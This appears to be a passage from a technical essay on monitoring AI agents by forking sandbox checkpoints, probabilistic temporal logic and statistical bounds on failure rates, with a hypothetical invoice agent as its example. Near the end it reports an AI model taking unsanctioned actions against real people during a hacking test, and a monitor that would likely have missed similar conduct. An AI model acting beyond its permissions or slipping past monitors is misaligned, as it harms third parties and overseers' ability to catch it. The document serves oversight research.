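An agent's language model is easy to copy because a hosted model normally works only from the context in each request. Sending the same context again gives a new continuation of the same text. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that early text-only tasks needed nothing more. But an agent with tools also deletes files, installs packages and starts programs, and cutting back its context doesn't undo those changes. Its owner therefore runs the tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and saves checkpoints of it. Engineers have built such systems mainly so that agents can search through alternatives and train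 on them, but a monitor could use the same copies.

An agent's files and running programs have to be restored together. Dong and colleagues explain that restoring only the files leaves a running program holding in memory contents that no longer exist, while restoring only the program leaves it working on files that have changed since. DeltaBox saves both between actions. It freezes the current layer of file changes and puts a new one on top, and it keeps a frozen copy of the agent's process from which it can start others. It has to copy little data, because an average step in their coding tasks changed about 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the files.

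*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bans background programs, so everything that lasts from one turn to the next is on disk and no processes need to be saved. It saves the whole disk after each turn, along with the agent's context at that moment. It does not branch between two tool calls in one turn, because the model has already committed to both. A monitor has the same constraint. If the model writes *read* and *pay* in a single turn, a copy made after *read* can only continue with *pay*, so the monitor must copy before the turn to see any choice.

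*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) copies a whole running container, including its processes, memory, files and internal network connections. The copies share each page of memory until one of them changes it. This suits programs that use a lot of memory, such as the chip-design tool Innovus. Six copies of one design session used a total of 12.2 GB of memory after they had diverged, compared with 27.9 GB using ordinary checkpoints.

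None of these three systems reverses changes in remote services. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for SQL databases. Before the agent's command changes any rows, the software saves the old values, and afterwards it records which rows were affected, all within one transaction. A rollback runs the corresponding undo operations in reverse order. The software rejects any call it cannot undo.

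| System | Files | Processes | Remote services | Agent's context | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | the task's repository | yes | no | yes, if the agent's program runs in the sandbox | 10.83 ms to save, 1.86 ms to restore |
| Planarian | the sandbox's disk | yes | SQL databases, by undo operations | not rewound | tasks take 1–3% longer |
| SPROUT | the whole disk | no, and no background programs allowed | no | yes | training steps take 2.28 hours instead of 3.77 |
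| TimeTravelContainer | the container's files | yes | no | only what is inside the container | 1.03 s or 3.01 s per copy, depending on the design |

The overhead figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The SPROUT figure compares training with and without branching. The TimeTravelContainer tests replayed fixed tool commands without a language model. Saving and reloading the same two designs by the usual method took 86.5 and 185.7 seconds. DeltaBox restores in 9.29 ms when it has discarded the frozen process and must rebuild it from disk.

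A monitor can copy the sandbox very quickly. Dong and colleagues made up to 64 copies at a time from one checkpoint, at 0.55 to 5.1 ms per copy. At 5.1 ms each, 299 copies take about 1.5 seconds. In the same tests, E2B, a sandbox that restores whole virtual machines, took 425 ms per restore, or about two minutes for 299. Restarting the agent and repeating its earlier commands took 14.2 seconds each time, or about 71 minutes for 299. These totals don't include the time the language model needs to generate the 299 continuations.

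### What no checkpoint brings back

A sandbox checkpoint covers only what is inside the sandbox. Dong and colleagues note that handling changes to a remote service requires mechanisms outside the sandbox, such as transactions run by the service, delayed outputs, or actions that compensate for those changes.

Some effects can't be undone. If 299 copies of the invoice agent ran freely, about three would pay the same invoice and about 296 would ask the manager for approval. The monitor should stop each copy when it proposes a call to *ask* or *pay*, before the tool runs. This is enough for the either-or rule, which doesn't concern anything later. A rule about a whole pile of invoices also concerns later steps, so the copies need a reply to continue. The owner can supply a test bank and a simulated manager, but the evidence then concerns the agent in that simulated setting.

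Other parts of the state keep changing while the monitor works:

- A manager who has already answered one copy remembers the request when the next copy asks.
- The clock runs on, so a copy started later may see a different date.
- The model's provider may update the model, or may hold hidden reasoning that the owner cannot send back.
- A provider or proxy that stores answers may return the original answer to a copy, in which case the copy repeats a choice and makes no new draw.

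Anything a checkpoint leaves out can bring back the same-state problem. Suppose the software offers the agent only *ask* while the approval service is up, and only *pay* while it is down. The monitor restores the sandbox twice, and the service fails in between. The first copy asks and the second pays, even though the agent never had both choices at once. This is the same problem as in System B, with the service's status in place of the hidden label.

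Starting all the copies together reduces this risk because outside conditions are then nearly the same for each copy. The owner can also replay recorded replies from outside services, or log the details that the checkpoint misses and combine only copies whose details match. But copies that match each other can still differ from the original. If the original had network access and the copies don't, two different choices among the copies show only that the agent had both options without network access.

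Undo operations need similar care. Guo and colleagues assume that no other user changes the part of the remote service that the agent can see. They also bar parallel copies from a service that offers only undo operations, because the copies would interfere with one another. A monitor would therefore have to try the continuations one at a time. Planarian also blocks calls that it cannot undo, which can hide a fault. If it blocks every payment, no copy can pay, even though the agent could in normal use.

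The agent's context has to match as exactly as its files. Planarian deliberately keeps the agent's memory of failed attempts after a rollback, which is useful for improving the next attempt. In a monitor, the second copy would then have information about what the first did, so the two would not start from the same state. SPROUT adds a new opening step to each restored attempt, based on a review of the earlier failure. When Liu and colleagues left this step out in one test, the share of tasks solved fell from 85.8% to 49.6%. A short addition to the context can thus change what an agent does next, so a monitor must restore the old context without additions.

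Matching files are much more common than matching states. Liu and colleagues searched their stored checkpoints for matches to 248 further runs. They found identical files for 91 of the runs, but an identical history of messages and tool calls for only 2. Small details such as timestamps and temporary folder names were enough to make the histories differ.

### Recording what could have happened

A log that also listed the choices at each state could show some branching without copying the agent. Achilleos and colleagues build on the theory behind this option, parameterized monitorability, which comes from 2018 work by Aceto and colleagues. A trace may record that a step was possible or impossible at a state. The "parameter" is which of these kinds of fact the trace contains, and it determines what a monitor can check.

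If the log showed that *ask* and *pay* were both possible after *read*, a single run would refute the either-or rule. If it showed that *ask* was impossible, a single run would refute [read]⟨ask⟩tt, which no number of copies can do. But a list of next steps does not reach as far ahead as a fork. The early and late deciders with their ledgers produce the same lists at every step, and the rule that separates them is:

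[read]([ledger][ask]ff ∨ [ledger][pay]ff)

The late decider breaks this rule and the early decider obeys it. A tree that splits after *read* can show the violation, but a single run annotated with the possible next events cannot. The annotations also don't help with endless retrying, because a finite log showing that another retry is possible doesn't establish whether the retries ever stop.

For a language model, part of this record already exists. The model's next-token probabilities amount to a global test of a single token, because they list every possible outcome without anyone having to control the conditions that determine which one occurs. If the agent must choose a tool immediately after reading, and the two tools' names start with different tokens, one list may show that both choices are possible.

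Usually the agent reasons before it chooses a tool. The probability that it pays is then a sum over every text that could lead to a payment, and no single list of next-token probabilities contains that sum. The owner could cut the reasoning short and force the model to name a tool, but that would test a different state. Instead, the owner can feed the model one text that ends in a payment and multiply the probabilities of its tokens. The product is the probability of that exact text, and a product above zero proves that the payment was possible. The same token probabilities can also help to bound a failure rate.

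Token probabilities can also be unavailable. Of the five models that Liu and colleagues used, only Qwen3.8-27B provided them in their setup. The probabilities leave out choices made by people and by tools, such as a labeller that samples its own answer.

Where the record is available, it shows a weakness in the rules themselves. If the decoder samples from the whole vocabulary, any agent that can use both tools after reading breaks the either-or rule, even if it would pay outright only once in a trillion readings. If the decoder discards unlikely tokens, whether the agent breaks the rule may depend on where the owner sets the cut-off.

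## When "can" is replaced by a probability

A decoder that samples from the whole vocabulary can produce any text at all. At each step a language model gives every token a score z, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A language model computes each token's probability using an exponential, which is always above zero, so every token has a nonzero probability unless the computer rounds it to zero. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is above zero too. Suppose a payment call takes 30 tokens and the model gives each a probability of one in a billion. The agent can then pay, with a probability of 10⁻²⁷⁰, so [pay]ff ("paying is impossible here") is false.

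Training favours models that keep a little probability on every word. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) point out in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that the penalty for a word in the training text is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. This penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Two things can still make [pay]ff true. One is truncation, which discards unlikely tokens but can also remove fairly likely ones. After "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so top-p sampling with p = 0.95 discards every alternative, including "was". If an agent had a 96% chance of starting a call to *ask* and a 4% chance of starting a call to *pay*, the same setting would rule out an immediate payment. But the agent might first write another sentence of reasoning, after which *pay* could be the likelier call, so truncation makes paying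 impossible only if it blocks every text that leads to a payment.

The other is a tool permission, which applies regardless of what the model writes. System B still satisfies the either-or rule under full sampling because its labeller determines which tool the agent gets.

Without truncation, then, what an agent "can" or "cannot" do depends almost entirely on its tools and permissions rather than on the model. The formula ⟨ask⟩tt is true of any agent with a working approval tool, even one that would use it only once in 10²⁷⁰ readings. An owner who cares how the model behaves needs to specify how likely each choice is allowed to be.

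### Rules with probabilities in them

Hansson and Jonsson's Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic (PCTL) puts a threshold on the probability of a set of runs. Younes (2004), in *"Black-Box" Probabilistic Verification*, gives a version with these parts, where θ is a number from 0 to 1:

| Formula | Where it holds |
|---|---|
| a | at states that carry the label a |
| ¬Φ | where Φ fails |
| Φ ∧ Ψ | where Φ and Ψ both hold |
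| P≤θ[X Φ] | where the next state satisfies Φ with probability at most θ |
| P≤θ[Φ U Ψ] | where, with probability at most θ, Ψ holds at some point and Φ holds until then |

The last two also have versions with ≥ in place of ≤. The formula F Φ, "eventually Φ", is short for tt U Φ, and G Φ means that Φ holds at every state from now on. For the invoice agent, each state is labelled with the name of the event that led to it, and *pay* again means paying without approval.

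A simple formula, such as P≤0.01[F pay], has one threshold. This one means that at most one run in a hundred includes such a payment. It is a weaker version of the payment ban, and an agent that pays once in 10²⁷⁰ runs satisfies it.

A nested formula has a threshold inside another. The either-or rule becomes:

P≥1[G(read ⇒ (P≥0.95[X ask] ∨ P≥0.95[X pay]))]

After every reading, one of the two steps must have a probability of at least 95%. The outer P≥1 means that this must hold almost surely (with probability 1). If System A asks with probability 0.99 and pays with probability 0.01, it breaks the original rule but obeys the new one. The new rule is probably closer to what the firm wanted.

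Dantas and colleagues include PCTL among the logics for agents' safety properties, but they judge a plan by a single trace, which gives no failure rate to compare with a threshold.

For short texts, software can calculate the probabilities. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) start from a prompt and follow only the most likely tokens at each step, up to a chosen share of the probability or a maximum number of tokens. They send the remaining probability to a terminal state and pass the resulting Markov chain to the model checker Storm. With the model Gemma, three tokens covered 90% of the probability on average.

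The true probability of a bad text lies between the calculated figure and that figure plus the probability assigned to the terminal states. This range widens quickly as the text gets longer. If three tokens cover exactly 90% of the probability at every step, there are about 3.5 billion possible texts of 20 tokens, and together they cover only 12% of the probability (0.9²⁰). An agent that reasons for pages produces text far too long for this calculation, so the probability has to be estimated by sampling.

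### Testing a threshold on sampled runs

Statistical model checking runs the system repeatedly, checks the property on each run, and uses the share of runs that satisfy it to decide whether the probability meets the threshold. *Probabilistic Verification for "Black-Box" Systems* (Younes, 2005) gives an example in which a system must reach a goal in time with probability at least 0.9. Of 100 recorded runs, 63 do so. If the system met the requirement, the probability of 63 or fewer successes would be at most about 5 × 10⁻¹³, so the test rejects that hypothesis.

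That figure is a p-value, which measures how surprising the data would be if the rejected claim were true. Younes stresses that it does not limit how often the test gives a wrong answer. A p-value is the best an analyst can get from a fixed set of recordings, but an owner who can rerun the agent can choose the test's error rates in advance.

Suppose the owner wants to tell a payment rate of at most 1% from one of at least 3%, with about a 5% chance of error either way, and will accept either answer for rates in between. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test keeps a running score:

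- A run without a payment subtracts ln(0.99/0.97) ≈ 0.0204.
- A run with a payment adds ln(0.03/0.01) ≈ 1.0986.
- At −ln 19 ≈ −2.944 the owner accepts "at most 1%", and at +2.944 "at least 3%".

If no run includes a payment, the test accepts the agent after 145 runs. A single payment during those runs postpones acceptance to the 200th run.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies such tests to AI agents, with the verdicts pass, fail and inconclusive. With a fixed sample, it takes about 100 runs to detect a drop of ten percentage points in an agent's success rate, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss. At $5 to $15 a run, checking 50 scenarios this way would cost $25,000 to $75,000. In Bhardwaj's experiments, the sequential test needed 78% fewer runs. The runs in those experiments were also much cheaper than the estimate assumes, at $227 for 7,605 runs, or about three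 cents each.

Language models are slow as well as costly. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) reports two statistical analyses of the same simulation, one with a language model controlling a single simulated agent and one without. Each analysis needed only 20 runs, but the one with the language model took 8,917 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds for the other.

Dropping runs that stop early can bias the result. In another of Younes's examples, the recordings of the same system end before the deadline. When they end, 39 of the 100 runs have reached the goal and 61 are undecided. An analyst who drops the undecided runs sees 39 successes out of 39 and concludes, with a p-value of 0.016, that the requirement holds, but the system reaches the goal by the deadline only 63% of the time. An owner who discards agent runs that hit a time or token limit makes the same mistake.

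### Thresholds inside thresholds

The inner part of a nested formula is about how likely the agent was to pay from the state it had reached. A single fresh run shows only whether the agent paid, so estimating that probability takes several continuations from the same state.

Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2004), in *Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems*, use ordinary recordings to sample what can happen from a state. When several recorded runs pass through the same state, their method treats the rest of each run as one sample. They tested it on a robot crossing a grid while a janitor wandered around. The requirement was a probability of at least 0.9 that the robot would reach the far corner in time and, on the way, stay in states from which it had at least an even chance of contacting its base soon. The requirement held for grids up to 13 by 13.

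The method requires each run to record the system's state. Younes adds that the system must also be a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities of everything that follows depend only on the recorded state. Otherwise the analyst can combine only runs whose entire histories match, and in the worst case there is only one such run.

Recording an AI agent's full context and environment meets Younes's condition, but then hardly any two runs match. A coarser record produces many matches, but the agent is no longer a Markov chain over the recorded states. An earlier method by Younes and Simmons avoids this tradeoff by starting new runs from any state on demand, which for an agent means forking.

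Even with forks, errors in the inner test affect the outer one. Suppose the limit is that at most one run in a thousand enters a state with a failure chance of 10% or more. If the inner test wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs, an agent with no dangerous states appears to exceed the limit by a factor of fifty. The inner test's false-alarm rate has to be well below one in a thousand, which takes many copies at each state.

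### Two systems that fresh runs cannot tell apart

Collecting more fresh runs might seem a slow but sure alternative to forking. Systems A and B show that it isn't. Let System A, after reading, ask or pay with probability 0.5 each. Let System B's labeller choose each label with probability 0.5, so that after half the readings the agent always pays and after the other half it never does. The rule is that after reading, the chance of paying is almost surely at most 0.6:

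P≥1[G(read ⇒ P≤0.6[X pay])]

System A satisfies the property because the chance is always 0.5. System B violates it because half of its runs reach a state where the chance is 1.

Each fresh run of either system gives *read ask* or *read pay* with equal probability, so any list of n results has probability 2⁻ⁿ under both. If a test using any number of runs returns the verdict that the rule holds with probability r for System A, it must therefore return that verdict with probability r for System B. Since the rule holds for A but not for B, the test is wrong about A with probability 1 − r and about B with probability r. These error rates add up to 1, so the test is no better than picking a verdict at random without using the data.

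More data can make the mistake look well supported. If an analyst applied the method of Sen and colleagues to System B and took *read* as the recorded state, 1,000 runs would give about 500 payments. If the true chance of payment were above 0.6, a count that low would have a probability of less than one in a billion, so the analyst would confidently approve a system that breaks the rule. The error would arise because the record leaves out the label.

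The verdicts were reversed for the original either-or rule, which A broke and B obeyed. Depending on the rule, fresh runs can therefore make an agent look better or worse than it is.

Pairs of forks separate the systems. The monitor lets the agent read, copies it with its label and tools, and compares what the two copies do:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Both pay | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Both ask | 0.25 | 0.5 |
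| They differ | 0.5 | 0 |

One disagreement proves that the system is not B. Agreement gives only statistical evidence, but that evidence builds up quickly, because five pairs from System A all agree with probability 1/32, or about 3%.

Pairs are not enough for every system. Let X be the chance of paying at the state the agent reaches by reading, which may vary from one reading to the next. Fresh runs reveal the average of X. Pairs also reveal the average of X², since both copies pay with probability X². These two averages fix the variance of X but not its largest value, as two further agents show:

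| Chance of paying after *read* | Rule | One run pays | Two copies both pay | Three copies all pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 in 80% of readings, 0.1 in 20% | obeys | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.173 |
| 0.7 in 50% of readings, 0.3 in 50% | breaks | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.185 |

Triples of runs can distinguish these two, but single runs and pairs cannot, however many are collected. In general, using k copies per reading gives the averages of X, X² and so on up to Xᵏ, and the averages of all powers of X determine its distribution.

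This is based on a theorem of Larsen and Skou. *Domain Theory, Testing and Simulation for Labelled Markov Processes* (van Breugel, Mislove and colleagues, 2005) extends the theorem to systems with a continuum of states and simplifies the tests. Its tests are finite trees of events, or "traces with branch points", and two states are probabilistically bisimilar exactly when they pass every such test with the same probability. The theorem concerns reactive machines, whereas an AI agent is closer to a generative one. The result also depends on the choice of tests. Kwiatkowska and Norman also compare processes by their probabilities of passing tests, but their equivalence is coarser than probabilistic bisimilarity, so their tests fail to distinguish some processes that are not bisimilar.

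### What fresh runs do establish

Fresh runs can still give an upper bound on how often an agent enters a dangerous state. Suppose a run ends in failure with probability at most ε. Call a state dangerous if the probability of failure from that state is at least δ, and let D be the event that a run ever enters a dangerous state.

1. Stop each run in D at the first dangerous state it enters.
2. Whichever state that is, the run goes on to fail with probability at least δ.
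3. So the probability that a run both enters a dangerous state and fails is at least δ × P(D).
4. That probability is part of the overall failure probability, which is at most ε.
5. So δ × P(D) ≤ ε, and P(D) ≤ ε/δ.

This is a case of the maximal inequality for martingales. A martingale is a random quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. The probability that a run will fail, recalculated after each step, is a martingale. It starts at ε or less, and the inequality limits the probability that it ever reaches δ.

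With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, at most 1% of runs ever enter a state from which the agent has a 10% or greater chance of failing. In PCTL, P≤0.001[F fail] implies P≤0.01[F P≥0.1[F fail]]. A simple formula, which fresh runs can test, thus yields a nested one. Other values of δ give other limits:

| Failure chance that counts as dangerous (δ) | Largest share of runs that can enter such a state, for ε = 0.001 |
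|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.1% |

The limit holds even if the monitor can't recognise the dangerous states, which may depend on a hidden label, a private line of reasoning or the tenth invoice of a long run. It covers all of these states together. A batch of clean runs can give a value for ε with a stated confidence, and the limit ε/δ then holds with the same confidence.

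The limit can't be any tighter without more information. An agent that enters a state with a 10% failure chance in 1% of its runs, and is otherwise safe, fails in 0.1% of its runs. So does an agent whose failure chance stays at 0.1% until the outcome is settled, without passing through a more dangerous state first. If the log hides the states, fresh runs of the two agents may look the same.

The limit also reaches zero only if ε is zero, and no sample can show that it is, so the limit can never confirm an "almost surely" rule like the one that System B breaks. For System B, a payment counts as failure, so ε is 0.5 and δ is just above 0.6. The inequality then gives an upper limit of 83% for the share of readings that leave the agent in a forbidden state, while the true share is 50%.

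The limit also applies only under conditions like those of the test. If the firm processes 10,000 invoices a day in separate runs, and the invoices resemble those in the test, at most about 100 runs a day will enter a state with a 10% failure chance. But a supplier who has learned which wording leads to such a state could send the agent into one with every invoice.

### When repetition can establish that something is impossible

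Even if no copy of an agent asks for approval, asking may still be possible with a tiny probability. Larsen and Skou dealt with this by assuming that every possible step has a probability of at least some known number m. If a step is possible from a given state, then n independent tries from that state all miss it with probability at most (1 − m)ⁿ. With m = 0.01, 299 tries without an *ask* rule out asking from that state with 95% confidence.

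*Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) uses the same assumption to decide what a system will do in the long run. Suppose a system has been moving back and forth between two states, and any exit has a probability of at least 0.01 each time the system visits the state it leads from. If there were an exit, the chance of not seeing it in about 500 visits to each state would be at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%, so the observer can stop the run after that many visits. A system may pass through several sets of states that look closed before it reaches one that is, so the algorithm requires more visits for each new candidate.

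This method gives statistical evidence on questions that no finite trace can settle, such as whether a program that keeps retrying a failed call will ever stop. It needs only the minimum transition probability and the ability to recognise a state when the system returns to it, not a list of the system's states. In many systems the minimum is easy to find, for example from known reaction rates in chemistry or from the text of a probabilistic program.

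AI agents seldom have a useful minimum token probability. Under full sampling, a token's probability may be one in a billion or less, and ruling out such a token with 95% confidence would take about three billion tries. Truncation sets a higher minimum. Just before top-p sampling keeps its last token, the tokens not yet kept have a total probability of more than 1 − p, and the last token kept is at least as likely as any other in that group. With p = 0.9 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its probability is therefore at least 0.1/50,000, or two in a million. Hewitt and colleagues describe epsilon sampling, which sets the minimum directly by discarding every token below a fixed probability. At their example value of 0.0003, ruling out a token with 95% confidence takes 9,985 tries.

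But an event's probability can fall far below the floor for tokens. If a payment requires 30 tokens, each with a probability of 0.0003, the payment's probability is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰⁶. The agent could also reach a payment through many different texts, and ruling out one token in one context does not rule out the other texts.

An agent also rarely returns to an earlier state, because its context normally grows with every token. An agent stuck retrying the same call is therefore in a new state each time, and the probabilities of its next actions may differ between the first retry and the five-hundredth. For example, it may become more likely to give up as failures accumulate in its context. Treating all the retries as one state would bring back the assumption that Younes criticised.

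An owner can realistically know the minimum probability if they designed the randomness. Suppose the firm's software has a spot-check feature that, when on, sends each invoice to a human reviewer with probability 0.05, whatever the model writes. If 59 invoices in a row go through without a review, the owner can conclude with 95% confidence that the feature is off.

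## What a batch of clean runs proves

If an owner doesn't know a minimum probability, like the one for the spot-check feature, they can't rule out a payment just because it never appears in testing. A batch of clean runs (runs without a violation) then gives only an upper limit on how often violations happen.

### No failures in n runs

Let p be the unknown probability that a run includes an outright payment. If the runs are independent and p never changes, the probability that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Let u be the rate at which this probability equals 5%:

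(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

An agent with p above u produces a clean batch less than 5% of the time. An owner who concludes "p is at most u" whenever a batch of n runs is clean therefore has at most a 5% chance of making a false claim, whatever p is. Since −ln 0.05 is about 3, u is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three.

The table applies this to a firm that processes 10,000 invoices a day in separate runs. The two costs per run come from Bhardwaj's work on testing agents. They are three cents, the cost in the experiments, and $5, the low end of the general estimate.

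| Clean runs | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Outright payments a day at that rate | Cost at $0.03 a run | Cost at $5 a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 99 | $9 | $1,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 10 | $90 | $15,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | one every 100 days | $90,000 | $15 million |

These rates can serve as ε in the ε/δ limit on dangerous states.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) uses the same bound to decide when an agent may take a type of action without human approval. By this bound, the failure rate could still be as high as 26% after ten clean runs. If we initially treat all failure rates as equally likely, the chance that the eleventh run fails is 1/12, or 8.3%. Lowering the bound to 0.5% takes 598 clean runs, and an agent that fails at that rate still has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 unattended actions.

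### When some runs fail

Clopper-Pearson limits extend the method to batches with failures. If x of n runs fail, the upper limit u is the rate at which x or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%:

Σ C(n, k) uᵏ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summing over k from 0 to x

With x = 0, only the first term remains, which gives the formula above. The lower limit is the failure rate at which the probability of x or more failures is 5%. A two-sided 95% interval uses 2.5% on each side.

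*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives a short proof that the upper limit is valid:

1. The higher the true rate, the less likely a batch is to have x or fewer failures.
2. So if the true rate is above the limit calculated from x, a result of x or fewer had a probability below 5%.
3. All the results that would put the limit too low are therefore in the lowest 5% of possible results, and the limit is too low at most 5% of the time.

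Each failure raises the number of runs needed to show that an agent's failure rate is low. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests software agents trained by trial and error, calculates that 45 runs with no failures are enough to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%. If one run fails, the total needed rises to 77.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that agents attempting one of its hacking challenges had acted against real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's model Mythos 5 took such unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the two-sided 95% confidence interval is 10% to 36%.

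### Checking repeatedly and stopping at will

These limits assume that the owner chose n before the first run. An owner who watches the results come in and stops when they look favourable has several chances to make a false claim.

*CORE-RL* suggests increasing the sample only when early results indicate that certification is still feasible. If an analyst does this with the figures above, the agent passes if its first 45 runs are all clean, and otherwise the analyst continues to 77 runs and accepts one failure. An agent that fails in exactly 5% of runs has a 9.9% chance of passing the first check and a 4.6% chance of failing it but passing the second. Its overall chance of passing is therefore 14.5%, although each check on its own had an error rate of 10%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) suggests stopping once the estimated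 failure rate has stabilised. This has the same weakness, because an estimate can settle for a while at a value that is too low.

Restarting the count after every failure is worse, because an agent that pays outright in 1% of runs will eventually produce 299 clean runs in a row, after about 1,919 runs on average. The scheme in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* carries this risk because it counts clean runs towards unattended use and resets the count to zero when a human rejects an action. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) makes the general point that a rule someone chooses after seeing the responses needs its own calibration.

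One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the attempts. *Many Steps into One* (2026) allows the j-th test an error of 6δ/(π²j²). Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the errors of all the tests add up to δ, however many there are. With δ = 5%, an owner who wants to show a failure rate of at most 1%, and uses new runs for each attempt, needs these batches:

| Attempt | Permitted error | Clean runs needed |
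|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04% | 348 |
| 2 | 0.76% | 486 |
| 3 | 0.34% | 567 |

Another remedy allows the owner to check after every run. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, recommend e-processes for this purpose, and note that they give wider intervals. An e-process works like a gambler's fortune. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the payment rate is below 1%:

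- After a clean run, the fortune is multiplied by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008.
- After a run with an outright payment, it is multiplied by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2.

If the payment rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1, and if the rate is higher, the average is below 1. The gambler can therefore expect a profit only if the rate is below 1%. The maximal inequality that gave the ε/δ limit also implies that a fortune with no expected profit has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The owner can check after each run and declare the rate below 1% as soon as the fortune reaches $20.

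This takes 373 runs if all are clean and 574 if one is not, compared with 299 and 473 for an owner who fixed the number of runs in advance. The multipliers are based on a guess that the true rate is about 0.2%. A bad guess makes the test slower but not invalid.

To get an upper limit that holds at every moment, one can average the fortune over all guesses from 0 to 1. When the gambler bets against a rate r, the average fortune after n clean runs is 1/((n + 1)(1 − r)ⁿ). Setting this equal to 20 gives the limit:

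u = 1 − (0.05/(n + 1))^(1/n)

The limit is 2.9% after 300 clean runs and 0.37% after 3,000, about three to four times what it would be if the number of runs were fixed in advance.

### Judges that miss violations

A log of tool calls is enough to show whether an agent paid outright. Checking other rules, such as a ban on misleading customers, requires a judge. The judge is often a classifier or another language model, and it will miss some violations.

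Suppose the judge catches a share s of violations. If a run contains a violation with probability p, the judge reports one with probability at least s × p. A batch of n runs without a report therefore limits s × p, and dividing by s gives a limit on p:

p ≤ (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s

With 300 runs and s = 0.8, the limit rises from 0.99% to 1.24%. False alarms don't affect this argument, because they only make reports more frequent.

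The owner usually has to estimate s as well. Suppose the judge catches 45 of 50 known violations. The lower limit on s is then 78%, with 97.5% confidence. The 300 runs give an upper limit of 1.22% on the rate of reports, also with 97.5% confidence. Dividing 1.22% by 0.78 gives an upper limit of 1.56% on the rate of violations. The chance that either of the first two limits is wrong is at most 2.5% + 2.5%, or 5%. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses the same rule, called a union bound, to combine two Clopper-Pearson limits.

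If the judge reports violations, some may be false alarms. If a share p of runs contain violations, and the judge flags a share s of those runs and a share f of harmless ones, the overall share of flagged runs is r = sp + f(1 − p), so p = (r − f)/(s − f). For example, if a judge catches 90% of violations, wrongly flags 2% of harmless runs and flags 3% of all runs, the estimated true violation rate is about 1.1%.

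The known violations used to test the judge must resemble the ones the agent would commit. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic finding that its offline monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in another incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made the conduct look justified. If the judge catches only one in ten violations of that kind, 300 runs with no reported violations are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate as high as 9.9%.

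### Three experiments with language models

Broadwater measured how many failures a few samples can miss. The test used 90 prompts from 18 risk categories and four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. Each model first answered every prompt three times at temperature zero, as in an ordinary benchmark, and then 100 times. For every model, fewer prompts were free of failures over 100 answers than over three. The zero-failure bound predicts this, since three clean answers exclude only failure rates above 63%, while 100 exclude rates above 3%.

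The results depended heavily on what the judge counted as a failure:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Also answering when the model should refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, asked how many responses a prompt can receive before the first unsafe one. They wanted a number L for each prompt such that, for 90% of new prompts, the first unsafe response comes no earlier than the L-th. Their method has four steps:

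1. Sample 500 responses to each training prompt, and train a model to predict from a prompt's text how long it will stay safe.
2. Choose a second set of prompts, and decide how many responses to sample for each before seeing any of them.
3. Estimate how often the predictions are too optimistic on this set, giving more weight to prompts that had a small chance of being sampled.
4. Raise or lower the predictions to the highest level at which this estimate is still at most 10%.

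The calibrated predictions were tested on 99,442 half-sentence prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts collection, which the small model Llama 3.2 1B completed about 30 million times in all. A classifier labelled each completion as toxic or not. The predictions held for close to 90% of prompts at every sampling budget. Without calibration they were too cautious, and with a simpler way of dividing the budget they often failed when the budget was small.

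The guarantee holds on average across prompts. One prompt in ten may produce an unsafe response sooner than predicted, and Davidov and colleagues warn that the 90% guarantee may not hold within a selected group, such as the prompts that look safest. They also treat the classifier's labels as correct and leave the effect of its errors to future work.

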